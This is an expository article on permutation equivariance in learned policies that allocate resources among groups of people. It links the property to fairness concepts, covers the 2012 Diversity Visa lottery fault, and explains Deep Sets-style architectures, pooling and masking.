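# Permutation equivariance in learned policies that decide over groups of people

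## What it means for a policy to ignore the order of a list

A function that takes a list and returns a list of the same length is permutation equivariant if reordering the input reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else. Machine learning researchers want this property when the items have no natural order, such as the points on the surface of a scanned object or the people in a pool of applicants.

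A population policy is a learned rule that takes a whole group of people as input and returns one decision for each of them. It might decide which patients get a treatment, which applicants get an interview or which households get a tax credit. "Learned" means that a training algorithm set the rule's numbers from data or from trial and error in simulation, instead of a person setting them by hand. The input is a table X with one row per person, containing recorded attributes such as age, income and a need score. The output is a column with one decision per row, so the person in row 5 gets the fifth decision.

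A table puts its rows in an order even when the group has none. In *Everything is Connected*, a short survey of neural networks for graphs, Veličković (2023) describes that order as arbitrary because the things in the rows are themselves unordered. In a table of applicants, for example, it should not matter who is listed next to whom. Order does matter in time series and language, and Xie and Tong (2025) point out in *Advances in Set Function Learning* that the sequence carries the structure there, so a network has to preserve it. In *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a book-length treatment, Bronstein, Bruna, Cohen and Veličković note that the cells of a pixel grid also have a fixed order, so a network may treat a cell's left and right neighbours differently.

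### Invariance and equivariance

A permutation is a reordering of the rows. A group of n people can be ordered in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways, which is 6 for three people and 3,628,800 for ten. A permutation can be written as a square matrix P of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. The product PX is the table X with its rows rearranged.

A function f is permutation-invariant if its single output is the same for every order:

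f(PX) = f(X) for every table X and every permutation P.

It is permutation-equivariant if it has one output per row and those outputs move with the rows:

f(PX) = P f(X) for every table X and every permutation P.

In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) designed neural networks for both the invariant and the equivariant case, and their experiments include a task of each kind. In one, the network received samples of 300 to 500 points and estimated the entropy of the distribution they came from, a measure of how spread out it is. The estimate is a single number for the whole sample, so it should be invariant. In another, the network received clusters of roughly 20 to 300 galaxies and estimated the redshift of individual galaxies, from which astronomers infer distance and age. If the galaxies are reordered, the estimates should be reordered in the same way.

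The average need in a group of people, the highest need and the total cost of treating everyone are facts about the group, so they should not change when a clerk sorts the file by surname. Decisions about individuals must be reordered in the same way as the individuals. *Geometric Deep Learning* ties the order of the output rows to the order of the input rows because otherwise nobody could tell which output belongs to which input.

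### Three applicants and one place

Applicants A, B and C have need scores of 7.0, 7.2 and 6.9 and compete for one place, which should go to the person with the greatest need. The network that scores them has also learned to add 0.5 to the score of whoever is in the first row.

| Order of the rows | Scores after the bonus | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7.5, 7.2, 6.9 | A |
| A, C, B | 7.5, 6.9, 7.2 | A |
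| B, A, C | 7.7, 7.0, 6.9 | B |
| B, C, A | 7.7, 6.9, 7.0 | B |
| C, A, B | 7.4, 7.0, 7.2 | C |
| C, B, A | 7.4, 7.2, 7.0 | C |

The differences in need between the applicants are smaller than the bonus, so need does not affect the result. Even C, who needs the place least, gets it by being first on the list.

In the notation, X = (7.0, 7.2, 6.9) and P swaps the first two rows. The policy returns f(X) = (1, 0, 0), which gives the place to A. Equivariance requires f(PX) = P f(X) = (0, 1, 0), which still gives the place to A, now in row 2. The policy instead returns (1, 0, 0) again, and B gets the place. The output is (1, 0, 0) in all six orders, so for this group the policy satisfies f(PX) = f(X), the equation by which Xie and Tong define invariance. It gives the place to a row rather than to a person. Without the bonus, f(X) = (0, 1, 0) and f(PX) = (1, 0, 0), and B gets the place in any row.

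A smaller bonus would be harder to notice. With a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.5, B wins in all six orders, because being in the first row raises A's score only to 7.1 and C's to 7.0. The policy still fails the definition, which covers every possible table, because an applicant with a score of 7.15 would beat B if listed in the first row.

A policy can learn such a bonus without anyone intending it. An ordinary network takes in a group by joining all the rows end to end into one long vector, as Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025) describe in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The need scores in rows 1 and 2 are then two different inputs, each with its own weights, and the network has to learn that they mean the same thing. If the people who got places in the training data were often near the top of the list, a bonus for the first row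 fits the data well.

### Scoring people one at a time

One way to avoid the problem is to score each person separately with the same function φ, so that the output for person i is φ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is that person's row. When A moves from row 1 to row 2, φ receives the same numbers and returns the same score, now in row 2 of the output, so the policy is equivariant. In the simplest version the scores are XΘ, with one set of weights Θ for every row, and (PX)Θ = P(XΘ) because matrix multiplication is associative. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) similarly proves that a team's joint policy is equivariant if all its agents act on the same parameters.

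Some proposed policies have nearly this form. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) derives a rule that selects patients for treatment when their "adjusted impactability" exceeds a threshold. This score captures the long-term consequences of treating or not treating them. As long as the threshold stays fixed, a patient's result depends only on that patient's row, so shuffling the rows does not change it.

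The difficulty begins when a decision about one person depends on the rest of the group, usually because they share a budget. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) studies an agency that cannot afford to treat everyone. One of its two rules ranks people by the ratio of benefit to cost and cuts the ranking off to fit the constraints, so whether someone is treated depends on who else has applied. Suppose a fourth applicant, D, arrives with a need score of 7.4. B loses the place although nothing in B's row has changed, so no function of B's row alone could have given both answers. The same dependence arises when the resource is divisible. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Resource Allocation Problems Through Permutation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Cai, Lim and Wynter, 2021) considers problems in which every recipient gets a share between 0 and 1 and the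 shares must add up to 1, so a larger share for one recipient means less for the others.

Coordination creates the same dependence even when there is no budget. Xu and colleagues give the example of two robots that fetch shelves in a warehouse. The best shelf for one robot depends on where the other is, but a robot whose input contains only its own position and the positions of the shelves cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the other robot's position.

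The policy must therefore take in the whole group but ignore its order. Xu and colleagues derive the form of such a policy as follows. For any equivariant f, define g(X, xᵢ) as the i-th entry of f(X), which is the decision for person i. Because g does not take the position i as an input, this definition works only if two people with identical rows always get identical decisions. Equivariance guarantees this. If xᵢ = xⱼ, swapping the two rows leaves X unchanged, so f(X) is unchanged too. But equivariance also requires entries i and j of f(X) to trade places, so the two entries must be equal. With xᵢ held fixed, g is also invariant to the order of the rows in X.

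An equivariant policy therefore uses one shared rule that combines a person's own row with information about everybody that does not depend on their order. Conversely, as Veličković points out for graphs, applying one such rule to every row makes the policy equivariant. *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate* (2019) illustrates the intuition with three agents, where swapping two of them should not change what the third does.

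### Policies that use chance

Giving identical rows the same decision is a problem when places are scarce. Suppose A's need score rises to 7.2, level with B's, and their rows are otherwise the same. A deterministic equivariant policy must give both the same decision, so if there is only one place, it must turn both away. A coin toss solves this, but the equivariance requirement must then apply to the probabilities of decisions.

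Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, state it for repeated decisions over many individuals whom only shared resource limits connect. Let s be the joint state of the group (its rows), a joint decision a (one entry per person), and π(a | s) the probability that the policy returns a when it receives s. The condition is

π(Qa | Qs) = π(a | s) for every permutation Q, every s and every a.

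A policy is equivariant in distribution if reordering the people and their decisions in the same way leaves every probability unchanged. A deterministic policy f puts probability 1 on a single joint decision, so the condition reduces to f(QX) = Q f(X) for every permutation Q of the list of people X.

In the tie between A and B, the permutation that swaps them leaves s unchanged, so they must be equally likely to get the place. If C has no chance, A and B each have a probability of one half. A single run still picks one of the two at random, and a second run on a shuffled table may pick the other. Here, an order effect, meaning a change in someone's decision caused only by the order of presentation, would be a change in these probabilities.

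The condition applies to joint decisions, so it is stricter than requiring that each person's individual chance not depend on list order. Suppose four applicants with identical data compete for two places, and the policy tosses a coin to admit either rows 1 and 2 or rows 3 and 4. Each applicant has a one-half chance in every order. But the applicants in rows 1 and 2 always get the same result, while those in rows 1 and 3 always get different results. The policy therefore fails the condition, because list position affects who is admitted with whom.

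Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, extend the definition to a system with a central platform. One of their applications is a taxi service that sets prices and sends drivers to different zones. The platform has its own state s⁰ and action a⁰, which a permutation of the drivers leaves alone:

π(a⁰, Qa | s⁰, Qs) = π(a⁰, a | s⁰, s).

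This formula has both kinds of symmetry. The probability of any given set of prices is invariant to the order of the drivers, while the routes are reordered along with the drivers who get them.

Papers in this literature use names inconsistently, so the equation is a better guide than the label. Cai and colleagues call a policy network "permutation invariant" if π(σ(x)) = σ(π(x)), which is equivariance, and Xu and colleagues call the same property "permutation equivariant". Tu and colleagues refer to Cai and colleagues' definition and use its name for the randomised version. In statistics, *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024) uses "G-equivariant" to describe a conditional distribution, where G can be any group of transformations, including reorderings. Other papers use "permutation invariant" literally. In *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*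 (2022), the policy returns one action for a whole collection of objects, and that action has no rows to reorder. In *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the term describes a single agent's policy, which ignores the order of the other agents, much like the function g above.

The most misleading term is "distributional equivariance" in *SymmPI* (2023), because it sounds like equivariance in distribution but is a weaker condition. Under it, the reordering is random, and the outputs need only have the right distribution over all reorderings. Suppose a rule gives the place to whoever is listed directly after the neediest applicant, returning to the top of the list if that applicant is last. If B is the neediest of A, B and C, the winning row is the first, second or third equally often over the six possible orders, which satisfies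 the weaker condition. But the winner still depends on the order, with A winning in three orders and C in the other three.

### Row numbers and attributes

Equivariance prevents a policy from using the row number, but not anything else in the table. Age, need and time of application are part of each person's row and move with it when the table is reordered, so an equivariant policy may use them, whether the effect is good or bad. For example, a policy that subtracts a point from everyone over sixty is equivariant.

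First come, first served is also equivariant if the time of application is a column and the policy picks the earliest time. A policy that picks the top row gives the same answer when the list is sorted by time, but if someone sorts the list by surname, it favours people whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

A position can easily become an attribute by accident. If a clerk numbers the applicants from the top of the page and stores the number as a column, a policy can add 0.5 for applicant number 1 and still satisfy f(PX) = P f(X) exactly, because any later shuffle moves the numbers along with the rows. The policy then rewards an applicant for being first on the clerk's page, and shuffling the finished table will not reveal it.

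## Why a person's place in the list should not matter

The case for equivariance rests on two older ideas about fair decisions. Anonymity comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual inputs such as votes and preferences into collective decisions. Equal treatment of equals comes mainly from the economics of fair division.

### Anonymity

*Social Choice Theory*, List's survey of the field, defines anonymity for a vote between two alternatives. Each person votes 1 for the first alternative or −1 for the second, and the rule is anonymous if reordering the votes never changes the decision. Majority rule is anonymous because it only adds up the votes. A rule that copies the first vote on the list is not anonymous, because it chooses the first alternative for the votes (1, −1, −1) and the second for the same votes in the order (−1, 1, −1). The mathematician Kenneth May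 proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that handles every possible list of votes, is anonymous, treats the two alternatives alike and responds positively to changes in the votes.

A vote has one result for everybody, so anonymity in voting is permutation invariance. When each person gets something different, the definition must also specify who gets what. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) studies rules that assign houses to people by lottery, based on how each person ranks the houses. Its anonymity condition is that renaming the people renames their lotteries in the same way. If each row of X is a person's ranking and the matching row of f(X) is that person's lottery, the condition is f(PX) = P f(X). It applies to each person's chances of getting each house, but not to the joint distribution of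 assignments, so it is weaker than equivariance in distribution.

The moral argument is that treating people differently requires a reason, and a row number is not one. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) quotes Calsamiglia's summary of how philosophers define equality of opportunity. In that summary, a person's well-being should not depend on irrelevant characteristics, and philosophers disagree mainly about which ones are irrelevant. People can argue about whether effort or talent is relevant, but a place in an arbitrarily ordered table is an easier case, because it is not a characteristic of the person and a clerk can change it by sorting the file. This also creates a practical problem, since whoever sorts the file can choose the winner if the policy favours the first row.

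One objection is that people sometimes should have unequal influence. List notes that when voters differ in reliability and those differences are known, the most accurate rule weights each vote in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five voters who are right 60% of the time, but not six. Weighted voting fails anonymity when the weights depend on positions in the list of votes. But if each voter's row contains both the vote and p, reordering the rows doesn't change the weighted sum. Permutation invariance therefore allows unequal weights as long as they are determined by what the rows contain.

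### Equal treatment of equals

Equal treatment of equals is the principle that people with the same relevant characteristics get the same outcome, or the same chance of it. Equivariance implies this principle. If P swaps two identical rows of the table X, the table stays the same, so f(X) = f(PX) = P f(X), and the two people's entries in f(X) must be equal. Ben Zaquen and Holzman give the same argument for anonymous lotteries.

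Mennle and Seuken (2020) point out in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* that the converse is false. Consider a policy that gives the place to row 1 if all the rows are different, and draws lots among everybody if any two are the same. It always treats equals equally. But A, B and C from the earlier example have different need scores, so whichever of them is listed first gets the place.

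Two identical rows are rare in a table with columns for income, date of birth and medical history. Equal treatment of equals would therefore constrain the policy very little, but equivariance would still constrain it, because equivariance compares the decisions for the same people in different orders. In the terms of Thomson's *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007), a survey of the economics of fair division, equal treatment of equals is a "punctual" requirement, which applies to each problem on its own, and equivariance is a "relational" one, which connects the choices made in different problems.

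### People who are nearly equal

Neither condition protects people who differ slightly. If B has a need score of 7.2 and A has 7.0, an equivariant policy may give B the place with certainty, even if the scores are too imprecise to support the distinction.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition for such cases, now usually called individual fairness. It needs a measure d(x, y) between 0 and 1 of how different two people are for the task at hand. A randomised rule M gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and D measures how far apart two of these distributions are. The condition is

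D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Suppose d is the difference in their need scores divided by 10. Then B's chance may exceed A's by at most 0.02, and A's may exceed C's by at most 0.01, since C's score is 6.9. Chances of 0.35 for B, 0.33 for A and 0.32 for C would satisfy the condition, but giving the place to B outright would violate it.

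Individual fairness does not imply equivariance either. A policy could use these chances when A is at the top of the list and give everyone a one-third chance otherwise. Both lotteries satisfy the condition, but B's chance depends on whether A is listed first.

The difficult part is choosing d, the measure of how different two people are. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that the condition only compares similar people. For two very different people, d is close to 1 and the condition allows almost any difference in treatment. Giving everyone the same chances satisfies the condition whatever d is.

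### Envy

An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have what somebody else got. Thomson traces the first formal statement of envy-freeness as a criterion for dividing resources to Foley in 1967, and shows that it can also be defined as the condition that no permutation of the outcomes would make anyone better off. These permutations move only the outcomes, whereas those in equivariance move people together with their outcomes. Envy-freeness implies a version of equal treatment, because two people with the same preferences who don't envy each other must regard their outcomes as equally good, though the outcomes need not be identical.

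An equivariant policy can still produce envy. Random serial dictatorship draws an order of the people at random and lets them choose in turn, so nobody's chances depend on their place in the original list. Ben Zaquen and Holzman note that it treats equals equally but is not envy-free. Suppose three people choose among three interview slots, K, L and M. The first prefers K, then L, then M. The second prefers K, then M, then L, and the third prefers L, then K, then M. Over the six possible orders, the first person gets M with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 1/6. If the first person likes L almost as much as K and mainly wants to avoid M, they would prefer the third person's lottery to their own.

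Conversely, an envy-free result can depend on someone's place in the list. *On the Fairness Literature* gives the example of divide-and-choose, in which one person cuts and the other picks. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, A values only chocolate, B values both equally, and each knows the other's taste. If A cuts, A can separate the flavours and get all the chocolate, leaving B content with the vanilla. If B cuts, B can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. A then takes the first piece and gets just over half the chocolate. Neither person envies the other in either case, but if the person in row 1 always cuts, A gets almost half the chocolate more by being in row 1.

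Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) show in *Preference-Informed Fairness* that individual fairness and envy-freeness can each be too strict. In their example, a university assigns interview slots to students, three of whom are similarly qualified but have different favourite employers. Individual fairness forbids giving each of them their favourite, because similar students would then get very different outcomes. Envy-freeness allows that, but it forbids denying an interview to a fourth student who wants the same one as one of the three, even if the fourth student's much lower grades justify the decision. Their alternative lets a student's outcome depart from individual fairness if the student likes it at least as much as some outcome that would have satisfied the condition.

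Equivariance permits all of these allocations, as long as the rows include the grades and preferences. It does not determine whether grades should outweigh preferences, or how much a small difference in grades should count. If A, B and C all want the same single place, envy-freeness requires equal chances for all three, individual fairness allows B a small advantage, and equivariance also allows B to get the place with certainty.

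### Discrimination through the columns

An equivariant policy may use any column, so it can deduct a point from every woman's score or reject everyone from a particular postcode. Shuffling the rows cannot reveal either practice. An auditor would have to change the entry for sex or postcode, keep the rest of the row fixed and see whether the decision changes.

Dwork and colleagues discuss a real advertising network that used browsing history, location and shopping behaviour to sort website visitors into 66 groups. The bank Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. The worry was that such a system could steer members of minorities towards worse offers. If each visitor's group depends only on that visitor's data, the system is equivariant whether or not it discriminates.

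Deleting the column for a protected characteristic may not help, because other columns can carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues call these redundant encodings. Postcode can stand in for race, as in redlining, where a company withholds services from certain neighbourhoods and thereby from the minorities who live there. Individual fairness can block this only if d does not count postcode as a relevant difference between people.

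Another safeguard is statistical parity, which requires the people who get a favourable decision to have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. It can catch a policy that rejects most women. But Dwork and colleagues show that a policy can satisfy statistical parity and still be obviously unfair to individuals. A company could offer its product to the right number of people from a minority but deliberately choose the least suitable ones, perhaps to support a claim that the group makes bad customers.

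### When order carries a claim

Sometimes order should count. People in a queue have given up time to be there, and letting a newcomer go ahead makes them wait longer for someone else's benefit. Ranking by seniority can honour an employer's promise to reward years of service. First come, first served is also easy to run and check, and it leaves an official little room for favouritism. A policy that ignored order in these cases for the sake of symmetry would discard information that the people concerned may regard as decisive.

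When a person's place in the list reflects a claim to priority, the basis for that claim should have its own column in the table. The person at the front of a queue has a claim because they have waited, so the table should include time of arrival. For seniority, it should include years of service. A time of arrival also shows whether two people arrived a minute or a month apart, which a row number does not. Because it is an explicit input, an auditor can change it to see how much it affects the decision, and an applicant can dispute it if it is wrong.

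Formally, this is always possible. Take any order-dependent policy f and add a column p that records each person's original position. A new policy F can use p to restore the original order, apply f and hand each decision back to its owner. Reordering the rows together with their position labels then reorders the decisions in the same way:

F(PX, Pp) = P F(X, p).

*Positional Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Learning Permutation Non-equivariant Wireless Policies* (2026) deals with antennas, where the best policy is not always equivariant. An equivariant network still has fewer possible functions to search through and learns more efficiently, so the method uses one and appends a vector of position labels to its input.

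The construction works equally well for bad reasons, such as the earlier bonus for applicant number 1. An explicit column helps because someone can ask what it stands for. "Hours waited" could be the basis for a person's claim, but "number on the clerk's page" could not, unless the clerk numbered people as they arrived.

Even a real arrival time may be a poor basis for a decision, because it can favour people who heard about a programme early or had a reliable internet connection on the first day. Whether it should count depends on the programme's purpose and what the organisers told applicants.

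### The 2012 Diversity Visa lottery

In 2011 the US State Department had to void a visa lottery because early applicants had won almost all the places. Ordinary software picked the winners, rather than a learned policy, but the fault was an order effect on a very large scale.

The diversity visa programme offers up to 50,000 visas a year to people from countries with low rates of immigration to the United States. The State Department selects about 100,000 winners, who may then apply for a visa. By law, it must issue the visas "strictly in a random order". According to the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the regulations set out three steps. A computer numbers the entries for each region, largely in order of arrival, and then puts those numbers in a random order. The Department selects winners from the top of the new order.

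Entries for the 2012 lottery opened on October 5, 2010 and closed on November 3. The appeals court counted almost 15 million entries, while the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in its earlier ruling in *Smirnov v. Clinton*, counted over 19 million. The Department had promised all entries within a region an equal chance, so applying early was not supposed to help.

The new program for the second step "didn't randomize", in the words of the appeals court. It took entries in the order they were stored, and 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days. If entries had arrived evenly over the thirty days, those two days would have made up about 7%. Most of the other winners applied later, but their entries had filled gaps that the database left on the hard drives during busy periods. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa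 Program Selection Process* (2011) found that the program had also selected several members of the same families. Relatives who applied one after another would have been stored next to each other, so they would have tended to win or lose together.

The State Department posted the results on May 1, 2011. Members of the public noticed the pattern of dates, and the Department closed the results page on May 5. By then 22,316 people had learned they had won. Some had quit their jobs, sold land or married so that a partner could come too. On May 13 the Department announced that the results were invalid. In its *Important Notice Regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program*, it told entrants that it would draw again from the original entries.

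A group of the first winners sued to keep their places. They argued that the selection had been random because nobody had intended the result. The District Court rejected this, reasoning that the law's "random order" requires equal chances and that the overwhelming majority of entrants had no chance. The appeals court agreed that the first draw was unlawful. Most of the plaintiffs did not win in the second draw, whose results the Department published in July.

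The Inspector General blamed inadequate testing. In November 2010, managers had decided to replace commercial software that had worked for years with a contractor's program. The tests checked only that each region's limit and the total number of winners were correct. Both are permutation-invariant, so they are the same whether a program draws winners at random or takes them from the top of the list. Checking whether shuffled entries produced different winners would not have revealed the fault either, because a working lottery also picks different people each time. The testers needed to compare the winners' entry dates with those of all entrants, and with 100,000 winners a single trial draw would have exposed the fault.

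## Networks that combine each person with a summary of the group

An equivariant policy applies the same rule to every person, using that person's row together with information about the whole group that does not depend on the order of the rows. The simplest way to supply that information is pooling, which combines the rows into one summary with an operation that ignores order, such as a sum, mean or maximum. Zaheer and colleagues developed this idea into a general network design called Deep Sets.

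For questions with a single answer, the design is

f(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)).

The network φ turns each row into a list of numbers, and a second network ρ turns the sum of these lists into the answer. A population policy needs one answer per person, and Zaheer and colleagues worked out what form a single layer must take in that case.

### A layer with only two weights

Suppose each person's row contains one number, so the group is a column x of n numbers. A linear layer multiplies x by an n × n matrix W, whose entry Wᵢⱼ is the weight of person j's number in person i's output. Without restrictions, W has n² weights, or 10,000 for a group of 100.

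Equivariance requires W(Px) = P(Wx) for every x and every permutation P, which means WP = PW. Multiplying both sides on the right by Pᵀ, the matrix that undoes P, gives

W = PWPᵀ.

The right-hand side is W with its rows and columns rearranged by the same permutation, so W must stay the same under every such rearrangement. Swapping persons k and l moves Wₗₗ to the place of Wₖₖ, so all diagonal entries must be equal. For any two off-diagonal entries Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ, some permutation sends i to k and j to l, because i differs from j and k differs from l. This permutation moves Wᵢⱼ to the place of Wₖₗ, so all off-diagonal entries must equal one another.

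W therefore has one value on the diagonal and one value everywhere else. If the value off the diagonal is γ and the value on it is λ + γ, the output for person i is

yᵢ = λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

Conversely, every layer of this form is equivariant, because the sum doesn't depend on the order of the rows. The network usually then applies a nonlinear function to each output, and the layer stays equivariant because the function is the same for every row. *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) had already proved the same theorem.

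With λ = 1 and γ = 1/3, the output for each person in a group of three is their own value plus the group mean. For the input (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3 and the output is (4, 5, 9). Reordering the input to (6, 1, 2) changes the output to (9, 4, 5), so each person keeps the same result.

Changing a single weight breaks equivariance. Suppose the weight of row 2 in the output for row 1 is 1/2 instead of 1/3. In the order (1, 2, 6), the person with value 1 gets 4/3 + 1 + 2, or about 4.33. If the other two people trade places, that person gets 4/3 + 3 + 2/3 = 5, despite still being in row 1.

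When the rows have several attributes, λ and γ become matrices that mix the attributes. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) writes this layer as a linear function of a person's own row plus another linear function of the sum of everyone else's rows. The two forms are equivalent because the sum of the other rows is the total minus the person's own row.

One such layer can do little for a policy that ranks people. In the example, it adds 3 to everyone's score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For the group to affect people differently, the network needs a nonlinear step after combining each person's own numbers with the summary. For example, a hospital might want to rank patients by severity in normal times but by chance of recovery when the average case is severe, and adding the same amount to every score cannot change the ranking that way.

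### From the layer to a policy

A complete policy of this kind has four steps:

1. A shared encoder φ turns each row xᵢ into a list of numbers hᵢ.
2. Pooling combines h₁, …, hₙ into one summary c.
3. The network returns c to every row, so that row i now holds both hᵢ and c.
4. A shared decision head ρ turns each pair (hᵢ, c) into a score or a decision for person i.

Shuffling the people shuffles the hᵢ in the same way and leaves c unchanged, so it also shuffles the decisions in that way. A network can repeat the second and third steps several times and remain equivariant, because a chain of equivariant steps is equivariant.

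Suppose the encoder passes on each applicant's need score unchanged, c is the mean of those scores, and the head gives a place to anyone more than 0.1 above c. For the earlier applicants A, B and C, with scores of 7.0, 7.2 and 6.9, the mean is 7.03, so only B gets a place. When D arrives with a score of 7.4, the mean rises to 7.125. D is now 0.275 above the mean and B only 0.075, so D gets a place and B loses theirs.

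But the design does not limit how many places it gives out. If A and B both scored 7.3, the mean would be 7.17 and both would get a place.

### Sum, mean or maximum

The choice of pooling matters most when people join or leave. Suppose a fund pays three households with needs of 1, 2 and 6. Under the sum rule, a household with need x gets 9x divided by the sum of all needs. Under the mean rule it gets 3x divided by the mean need, and under the maximum rule it gets 6x divided by the maximum need. In the original group, each household gets its need under all three rules. The table shows what the household with need 2 gets when the group changes, with the fund's total spending in brackets.

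| Change | Sum rule | Mean rule | Maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 (9) | 2.00 (9) | 2.00 (9) |
| Need 3 joins | 1.50 (9) | 2.00 (12) | 2.00 (12) |
| Need 10 joins | 0.95 (9) | 1.26 (12) | 1.20 (11.4) |
| Need 0 joins | 2.00 (9) | 2.67 (12) | 2.00 (9) |
| Need 1 leaves | 2.25 (9) | 1.50 (6) | 2.00 (8) |
| Need 6 leaves | 6.00 (9) | 4.00 (6) | 6.00 (9) |
| Every household gains a twin | 1.00 (9) | 2.00 (18) | 2.00 (18) |

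Under the sum rule, the fund always spends 9, so any newcomer with a need reduces what the others receive. Under the mean rule, the fund spends 3 per household. A newcomer of average need therefore doesn't change what the others receive, but if the household with need 1 leaves, the others receive less, because the fund shrinks by 3 and saves only 1. Under the maximum rule, the neediest household always receives 6, and an arrival or departure changes what the others receive only if it changes who is neediest.

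A policy whose only summary of the group is the mean or the maximum cannot keep to a fixed budget, because neither changes when every person is duplicated. It would also need the number of people, or the budget per person, as an input. Sum pooling can supply the number of people. Zaheer and colleagues give the example φ(x) = (1, x), whose sum contains both the number of people and the total of their values. Dividing the total by the number gives the mean.

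Errors also affect the summaries differently. Suppose there are 300 households, 100 of each kind, and a clerk types 60 instead of 6 for one of them. The mean rises from 3 to 3.18, so everyone else's payment falls by about 6% under the mean rule. Under the maximum rule, their payments fall by 90% because the maximum rises from 6 to 60.

The weakness of the sum is that it grows with the group. A decision head that has learned from groups of ten with a total need of about 30 has no experience of the total of 300 that a group of a hundred would produce, whereas the mean is about 3 in both. Xu and colleagues replaced the sum with the mean for this reason in their policy for teams of agents. Each of their layers computes

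v(xᵢ) + tanh(u(mean of x)),

where v and u are small networks. The function tanh returns values between −1 and 1, which also limits how far the group can shift anybody's result within one layer.

The operation that works best varies between experiments. Zaheer and colleagues report that a layer using the maximum works better in some applications. But in a task that involved completing a list of related words, such as names of big cats, their network with sum pooling did better than a similar one with maximum pooling on the two larger of three vocabularies.

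### Empty rows

Computers process groups in batches, and the tables in a batch normally need the same number of rows. Software therefore pads the smaller groups with empty rows, usually zeros. If the network treats these rows as people, they distort the summary. The group (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3, but adding two rows of zeros lowers it to 1.8. A person's result would then depend on the size of the other groups in the batch.

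The remedy is a mask, a column that contains 1 for each real row and 0 for each empty one. Rashid, Aliyu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Hierarchical Machine Learning for Joint Resource Allocation and Slice Selection*, describe a complete example. Their network divides radio bandwidth and computing power among wireless devices, whose number varies. It follows the four steps above, and its summary is a masked mean,

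c = (m₁h₁ + … + mₖhₖ) / (m₁ + … + mₖ),

where k is the number of rows after filling up and mᵢ is the mask. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Masking is necessary even with sum pooling, because an encoder can turn a row of zeros into numbers other than zero.

The mask is also used at the output, where the network turns scores into shares with a softmax. The softmax replaces each score l by eˡ and divides by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. Without a mask, an empty row with a score of zero would still receive a share, since e⁰ = 1. Rashid and colleagues set the scores of empty rows to minus infinity, which makes their shares exactly zero. They also add one artificial entry for capacity that the network leaves unused. If three devices and this extra entry all have a score of zero, each gets a quarter. If two empty rows with a score of zero were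 included without a mask, each entry would get a sixth, and a third of the resource would go to the empty rows.

With a mask, equivariance means that shuffling the rows and the mask together shuffles the outputs in the same way. If a program reorders the people but not the mask, the network may exclude a real person and include an empty row instead.

Rashid and colleagues trained their network on 5,000 simulated cases to copy the solutions of an exact optimisation program. The network cut computing time by 86.1% and, in groups of 30, kept the devices' total delay within 6.1% of the optimum. Its errors were larger in small groups, which the researchers attribute to the limited information there. For the shares of individual devices, part of the difference arises because the average share is smaller in larger groups. With 30 devices it is at most 1/30, so the absolute errors tend to be small.

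### What these networks can represent

Segol and Lipman (2019), in *On Universal Equivariant Set Networks*, proved that a network can share one encoder, one summary and one head among all people and still be universal for groups of a fixed size. Universal means that, with suitable weights and enough width, the network can come as close as desired to any continuous equivariant function on a bounded range of inputs.

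A network that treats each row separately is not universal. Suppose the correct output for each person is the group total. In one group everybody has the value 0, and in another the first person has 1 and the rest have 0. The second person's row is 0 in both groups, but their correct output is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. A row-by-row network returns the same number for that person in both groups, so it is wrong by at least 1/2 in at least one of them.

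Adding a single pooled layer makes the network universal. The proof uses the power sums

sⱼ = x₁ʲ + x₂ʲ + … + xₙʲ, for j = 1, …, n,

which together determine the n values except for their order. The values 1, 2 and 6 have the power sums 9, 41 and 225, and no other three numbers do. Segol and Lipman show that in every equivariant polynomial, the output for person i is a polynomial in xᵢ whose coefficients depend only on the power sums. An encoder can therefore compute the powers of each value, a pooled layer can add them up, and a shared head can combine the sums with xᵢ. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, and averaging over all n! orders makes them equivariant without increasing the error.

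They also tested networks on a problem much like choosing applicants under several budgets. Each of 50 items had a value and three costs, and the network had to pick a valuable subset while staying within a limit on each cost. A solution succeeded if it respected the limits and came within 10% of the best possible value. The universal networks performed about equally well, the row-by-row network did worse, and an ordinary network with the same number of weights did much worse on new cases. Their proof allows for a width of more than 316,000 numbers per item in this problem, but the networks they tested used at most 100.

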